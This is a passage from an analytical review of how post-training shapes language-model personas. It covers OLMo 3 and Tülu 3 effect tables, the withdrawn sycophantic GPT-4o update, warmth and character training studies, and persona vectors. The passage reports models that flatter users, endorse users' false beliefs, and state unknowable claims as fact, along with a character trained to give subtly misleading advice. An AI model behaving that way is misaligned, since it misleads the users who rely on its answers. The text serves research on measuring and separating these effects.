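| OLMo 3 | Base to SFT | 0.89 | .639 | .966 |
| OLMo 3 | SFT to DPO | 0.87 | .936 | .274 |
| OLMo 3 | DPO to final model | Very small | .990 | .966 |
| Tülu 3 | Base to SFT | 1.26 | .755 | .636 |
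| Tülu 3 | SFT to DPO | 0.68 | .962 | .219 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO to final model | Very small | .983 | .972 |

In both models, a single multiplier describes the changes from DPO much better than those from SFT. Small changes might be easier to describe this way, which could explain part of the contrast in Tülu 3. Size can't explain the contrast in OLMo 3, where SFT and DPO changed the effects by nearly the same amount. R is high again in the last stage only because there was hardly any change to explain.

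OLMo 3's SFT strengthened the effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The published figures imply that the single multiplier that best describes the change in effects was about 1.2 for SFT, compared with 1.7 for DPO. SFT thus changed which attributes mattered, while DPO mostly made the model respond more strongly to the same ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about DPO from model activations, although in their study DPO weakened undesirable traits instead of strengthening ordinary ones.

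Rescaling leaves a good deal unexplained, since R is .22 to .27 even for DPO. For the step from base model to SFT, Zhou and colleagues gave each combination of attribute and task its own multiplier, fitted on 181 questions and tested on 45 new ones. In OLMo 3 this raised Q² by 3.1 points, from about .62 to .66, a reliable but small gain. About a third of the variation in the effects is still unexplained. Multipliers also can't represent an effect that is absent in the base model and created by SFT, because multiplying zero always gives zero.

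The pattern of multipliers is largely specific to one model and one prompt wording. Patterns from six other models predicted OLMo 3's effects less well than its own did. When the researchers reworded the prompts, multipliers fitted to the new wording did better than the old ones adjusted only for overall strength, in all six pairs of models they tested. Attributes also matter less in practice than their effects in short descriptions suggest. In base models, an attribute inserted into a full personal profile had at most 10 percent of the effect it had by itself.

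These results describe how models respond to assigned personas, not the character they have by default. Each effect is a difference between two personas, so any change that training makes equally to every persona cancels out. If DPO made a model more cautious by the same amount in every persona, users would meet a more cautious Assistant, but the effects in this study would not change.

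## Models trained to be warmer or to have a given character

In 2025, users objected to two changes in ChatGPT's default Assistant. In April OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people, and in August many users found the new GPT-5 cold. The problem with GPT-4o was mainly what it would agree with, while the complaints about GPT-5 were mainly about how it wrote. Researchers have also trained models to be warm, or to have a particular character, and then measured behaviour they hadn't set out to train. These experiments can show whether a change in wording comes with a change in behaviour.

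### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the update's effects, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive but had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

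The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Like a preference pair, a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer's tone or the fact that it agreed with them.

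OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers were more concerned about the new tone and style, although some also felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The testers noticed the change in wording before anyone measured the change in disposition. Because one update altered both, the episode can't show whether either caused the other.

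### GPT-5 and the adjustments for warmth

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that its answers were shorter and less engaging, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). On August 8 OpenAI promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced. It then made GPT-5 friendlier by adding more phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

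Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. The difference depends on when the praise appears. A model that opens every reply with "Good question" is using a genre formula that expresses no judgement, while one that praises a weak question because the user seems to want praise is flattering them. Either model might still correct a false claim in the question, so a test of agreement has to include the rest of the reply.

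OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the next update, released on October 3, was better at recognizing distress and guiding people towards real-world support. It scored 0.926 on a mental health test, compared with 0.273 for the August 15 version, and 0.976 on a test of emotional reliance, compared with 0.507. OpenAI created both tests after the August version came out and ran them on it retrospectively.

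OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on November 12, announces a model that is "warmer by default" and shows its answers beside those of its predecessor. When a stressed user asks for ways to relax, both models give nearly the same advice, including breathing exercises, music, a walk, stretching and a warm shower. GPT-5.1 adds a more personal tone and a line of reassurance, first addressing the user by name and telling him that his stress is "totally normal".

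In another pair, the content changes too. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that "most people probably didn't think that", whereas GPT-5.1 answers "no, they didn't". The second answer is more conversational, but it states as fact something the model can't know. OpenAI chose these examples, and its announcement includes no figure for sycophancy, so the examples don't show how often a warmer tone comes with a bolder claim.

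OpenAI now treats tone largely as a setting. With GPT-5.1 it offered presets such as Professional, Candid and Quirky, which work with all its chat models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe separate later changes to style and agreement. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, made replies more natural in conversation and less often long or full of bullet points. On August 18, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false premises. A developer can write separate rules for style and agreement, but training on one may still change the other.

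### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT, balanced across refusals, factual answers, creative writing, technical help, advice and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and facts. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

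To check that the style had changed, they used the small model GPT-2 to estimate how probable a text t is after different introductions. In outline, the warmth score is

W(t) = log P(t | "My friend said") − log P(t | "The stranger said")

The full version also uses *lover*, *mentor* and *idol* on the warm side, and *enemy*, *examiner* and *dictator* on the cold side. A text that is twice as probable after the warm introduction scores log 2, or about 0.69. The score measures how well the wording fits a close relationship between speaker and listener, which is part of the situation that defines a register. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested the models at that point. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

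The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and 125 on disinformation. In some versions the user also mentioned a feeling, such as sadness, or a wrong answer they believed. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

| Questions | Additional errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
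| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| Average, nothing added | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across the tasks, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. Ibrahim and colleagues also give a range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, which is well above the average increase for any of the four tasks and presumably describes particular models in the worst conditions.

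Warm models accepted false beliefs more often, but they also made more errors when the user stated no belief, so training may not have given them a special tendency to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues' regression implies that warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.53. Suppose an original model is wrong 20 percent of the time on plain questions and 40 percent of the time when the user states a false belief. Multiplying the odds by 1.53 raises these rates to 27.7 and 50.5 percent. The gap between the warm and original models is then 7.7 points on plain questions and 10.5 points when the user states a false belief. This growth in the gap is close to that in the table, even though warmth has the same effect on the odds in both cases. Whatever the reason, a user with a false belief would still hear more agreement from a warm model.

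The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### The control trained to be cold

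To test whether any further training makes a model less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

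The researchers used the same training settings for the warm and cold versions of the open models. For GPT-4o, they used a lower learning rate for the cold version because its training was less stable, which may partly explain why that version stayed close to the original. The results for Qwen and Llama don't have this problem, and they show that the warm replies caused the damage, rather than further training on these conversations by itself.

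The researchers also gave three original models a system prompt with the same instructions for warmth. Accuracy fell again, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. Wording and behaviour therefore changed together whether the warmth came from training or from a prompt.

### Did the training data carry attitudes as well as style?

The warm replies differed from the originals in more than register. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the instructions for rewriting them. These specify contractions, an informal style and an inclusive *we*, which are matters of register, but also reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, which are things a speaker does. The instructions for the cold replies remove the reassurance and validation along with the warm wording.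 Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings could also learn to validate beliefs. When asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm version of Mistral Small apologized for an earlier mix-up and told the user they were "absolutely right", although the question as printed makes no claim. The model seems to have learned to concede as well as to use friendlier vocabulary.

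The rewriting may also have changed the substance of some replies. The researchers compared 50 of the warm replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, or 220 of the 3,667 replies. If a few of those replies softened corrections, they would have taught the models directly to avoid contradicting users.

One reply is that the instructions required every fact to stay the same, so the data were supposed to show the models comforting upset people, not telling them that the Earth is flat. If they did, the models generalized from comforting people to telling them falsehoods, a change of disposition that nobody put into the data. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from human text will find the two together. On this view, the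 base model already associates warmth with avoiding contradiction, and warmth training strengthens that association.

An experimenter would have to vary register and attitude independently to separate them. Each of these invented replies to the tenant who wants the whole deposit back gives the same correct advice.

| | No validation | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | He can keep some of it. That burn's down to you. | I'm so sorry, that's a rotten thing to deal with. He can keep some of it, though, because of the burn. |
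| Formal | The landlord may retain part of the deposit to cover the burn. | Your distress is entirely understandable. The landlord may nevertheless retain part of the deposit to cover the burn. |

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm replies combine casual wording with validation of feelings, and their cold replies have neither, so their comparison can't show whether register or attitude explains an increase in errors. An experimenter could separate the two by training four copies of a model, one on each combination of casual or formal wording with or without validation. If both casual versions made more errors than both formal ones, register would be responsible. If errors rose only in the versions that validate feelings, the cause would be the attitude.

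Their other tests give only weak evidence that a model has to start writing warmly before it goes wrong. Most models' scores didn't fall on the general knowledge test, which is multiple choice and leaves no room for a warm tone. But scores also held up on the mathematics test, which required written answers. Warmth may do the most harm on questions where a correct answer could disappoint someone, which is seldom true of arithmetic.

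### Eleven trained characters

Companies use the term "character training" for shaping an assistant's persona during post-training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving, sycophantic and misaligned ones.

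For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to bring levity to serious topics. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these texts with SFT.

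The characters persisted well. In one test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier identified the character from the second answer with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.95. For models trained without the self-descriptions and self-conversations, the score was only 0.66 to 0.84. However, the classifier could have relied on vocabulary and tone, so its success doesn't show that the models' dispositions also changed.

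Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing manner more than content. For example, they asked versions of Llama where to buy steroids. All declined, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one compared patience to a river carving stone. The method changed the model's register but not its disposition to refuse, at least for this request.

They also measured which traits a model tends to express. They told it to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another model judged from the reply which one it had chosen. Training for the loving character raised the correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to express opposing traits, although the statements described only the desired ones. Character training therefore changes more than the written description covers, much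 as warmth training changed more than tone. Many of the traits, such as *formal* and *colloquial*, are themselves matters of style, so this measure also doesn't separate wording from disposition.

The researchers tested three of the characters on TruthfulQA, one of the question sets Ibrahim and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "flourishing" character tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and the loving one validates feelings.

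| Model | Before training | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Qwen's loving version lost 7.3 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference, though Maiya and colleagues regard only the misaligned character's losses as notable. Warmth probably did not cause this loss, since the candid character lost almost as much and the loving versions of the other two models had no significant losses. The scores are based on the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so they may miss errors that a warm model makes when it writes freely, as in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

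The misaligned character was less accurate in all three models, but it was trained to be. Its written description calls for plausible advice that misleads people, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. The sycophantic character's description likewise covers both praise and constant agreement. When training targets both wording and behaviour, both will change, so the results can't show whether training one alone would have changed the other.

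### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for character traits in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, then compares activations from responses that express the trait with activations from responses that don't. The difference between the two averages is called the persona vector. It is much like the Assistant Axis, and researchers can steer with it in the same way. They can also track how far activations move along the vector during fine-tuning, which lets them detect a change of character without having to recognize it in the text.

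Like the Assistant Axis, a persona vector may contain register as well as disposition, for instance if the sycophantic responses used to compute it are also more effusive than the others. Strong steering can distort both wording and content. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama towards sarcasm and asked whether vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money, it wrote in capitals about a "SCIENTIFIC MASTERPIECE" and ended in a long chain of hyphenated words. Their character-trained Llama gave a sarcastic reply that still answered the point about doctors' pay.

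Persona vectors could help explain the results of warmth training. A researcher could compute a sycophancy vector from sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses that match in tone, then subtract it from a warm model's activations. If the model stopped agreeing with false beliefs but still wrote warmly, its agreement and its warm wording would have separate causes inside the network. If it also became cold, the two would be harder to separate.

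### Further pretraining on different kinds of text

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on eleven selections of text, each with about 69 million tokens, without giving it any example answers. The "legal analyst" version, for instance, was trained on court documents, and the "technical communicator" on Stack Exchange and GitHub. They then gave each version a 1,000-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits.

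Extraversion scores fell in all eleven versions, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16. But the original model's averages on the five traits ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44, close to the average of 3 and standard deviation of 1.41 expected from random answers on a five-point scale. The questionnaire therefore gives little evidence that the original model had a personality, and changes of a few tenths of a point could reflect a new way of picking options. Self-reports have also been poor guides to how models behave.

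Wang and colleagues conclude that features of the training text cause the traits, and name imperative sentences as a source of extraversion. Their figures don't support the claim about imperatives. Across the eleven versions, the share of imperatives in the training text correlates with extraversion at about −0.32. The claim predicts a positive correlation, and with so few models, this result is compatible with no relation. The mathematical texts had by far the most imperatives, but the version trained on them scored below the average of the eleven on extraversion.

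A more basic limit of the design is that the researchers measured the language of the training texts but not of the models' answers, so they can't tell whether wording and traits changed together. Court documents and programming forums also differ in subject and attitude as well as register, so isolating register would require training on the same content written in different registers.

### A recipe that specifies register

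Such data are becoming easier to produce. For *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages by rewriting existing ones. Their method mainly changes the user's side, rewriting each message in the style of one of 743,010 invented people while keeping the request the same. Settings control features such as punctuation, abbreviations and typing errors. A model given the person's description then writes a new reply. The description doesn't appear in the training data, so a model trained on the conversations has to infer a suitable style from the user's messages.

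For 234,723 of the conversations, the researchers also gave the assistant one of twelve personas. Each persona has settings for register, structure, density, warmth, explanation, jargon, certainty and emoji. Some have signature touches, which appear in a reply with a probability of 0.25. The recipe therefore specifies both a register and something like an idiolect. Because register and warmth are separate settings, an experimenter could use a similar recipe to produce the four kinds of reply to the tenant. The experimenter would need to hold certainty constant, because a more certain reply often makes a different claim.

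Doan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Apertus 1.5 8B on their restyled conversations and, for comparison, another on the originals. The first model adapted its style more closely to the user, and when judges compared answers of equal length to real requests, they preferred its answers. It performed about as well on tests of ability, except in mathematics. Restyling only the user's messages and keeping the old replies made the model worse at following instructions, so the new replies were necessary.

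This is evidence that training can change how a model adapts its wording while leaving most of its abilities intact. However, the warm models also kept most of their test scores, and their errors appeared when they answered freely. A model that has learned to match a user's style might also match the user's opinions. Ability tests wouldn't reveal this, but researchers could detect it by asking the model the same questions with and without a false belief stated in the prompt, phrased in both the user's style and a neutral one.
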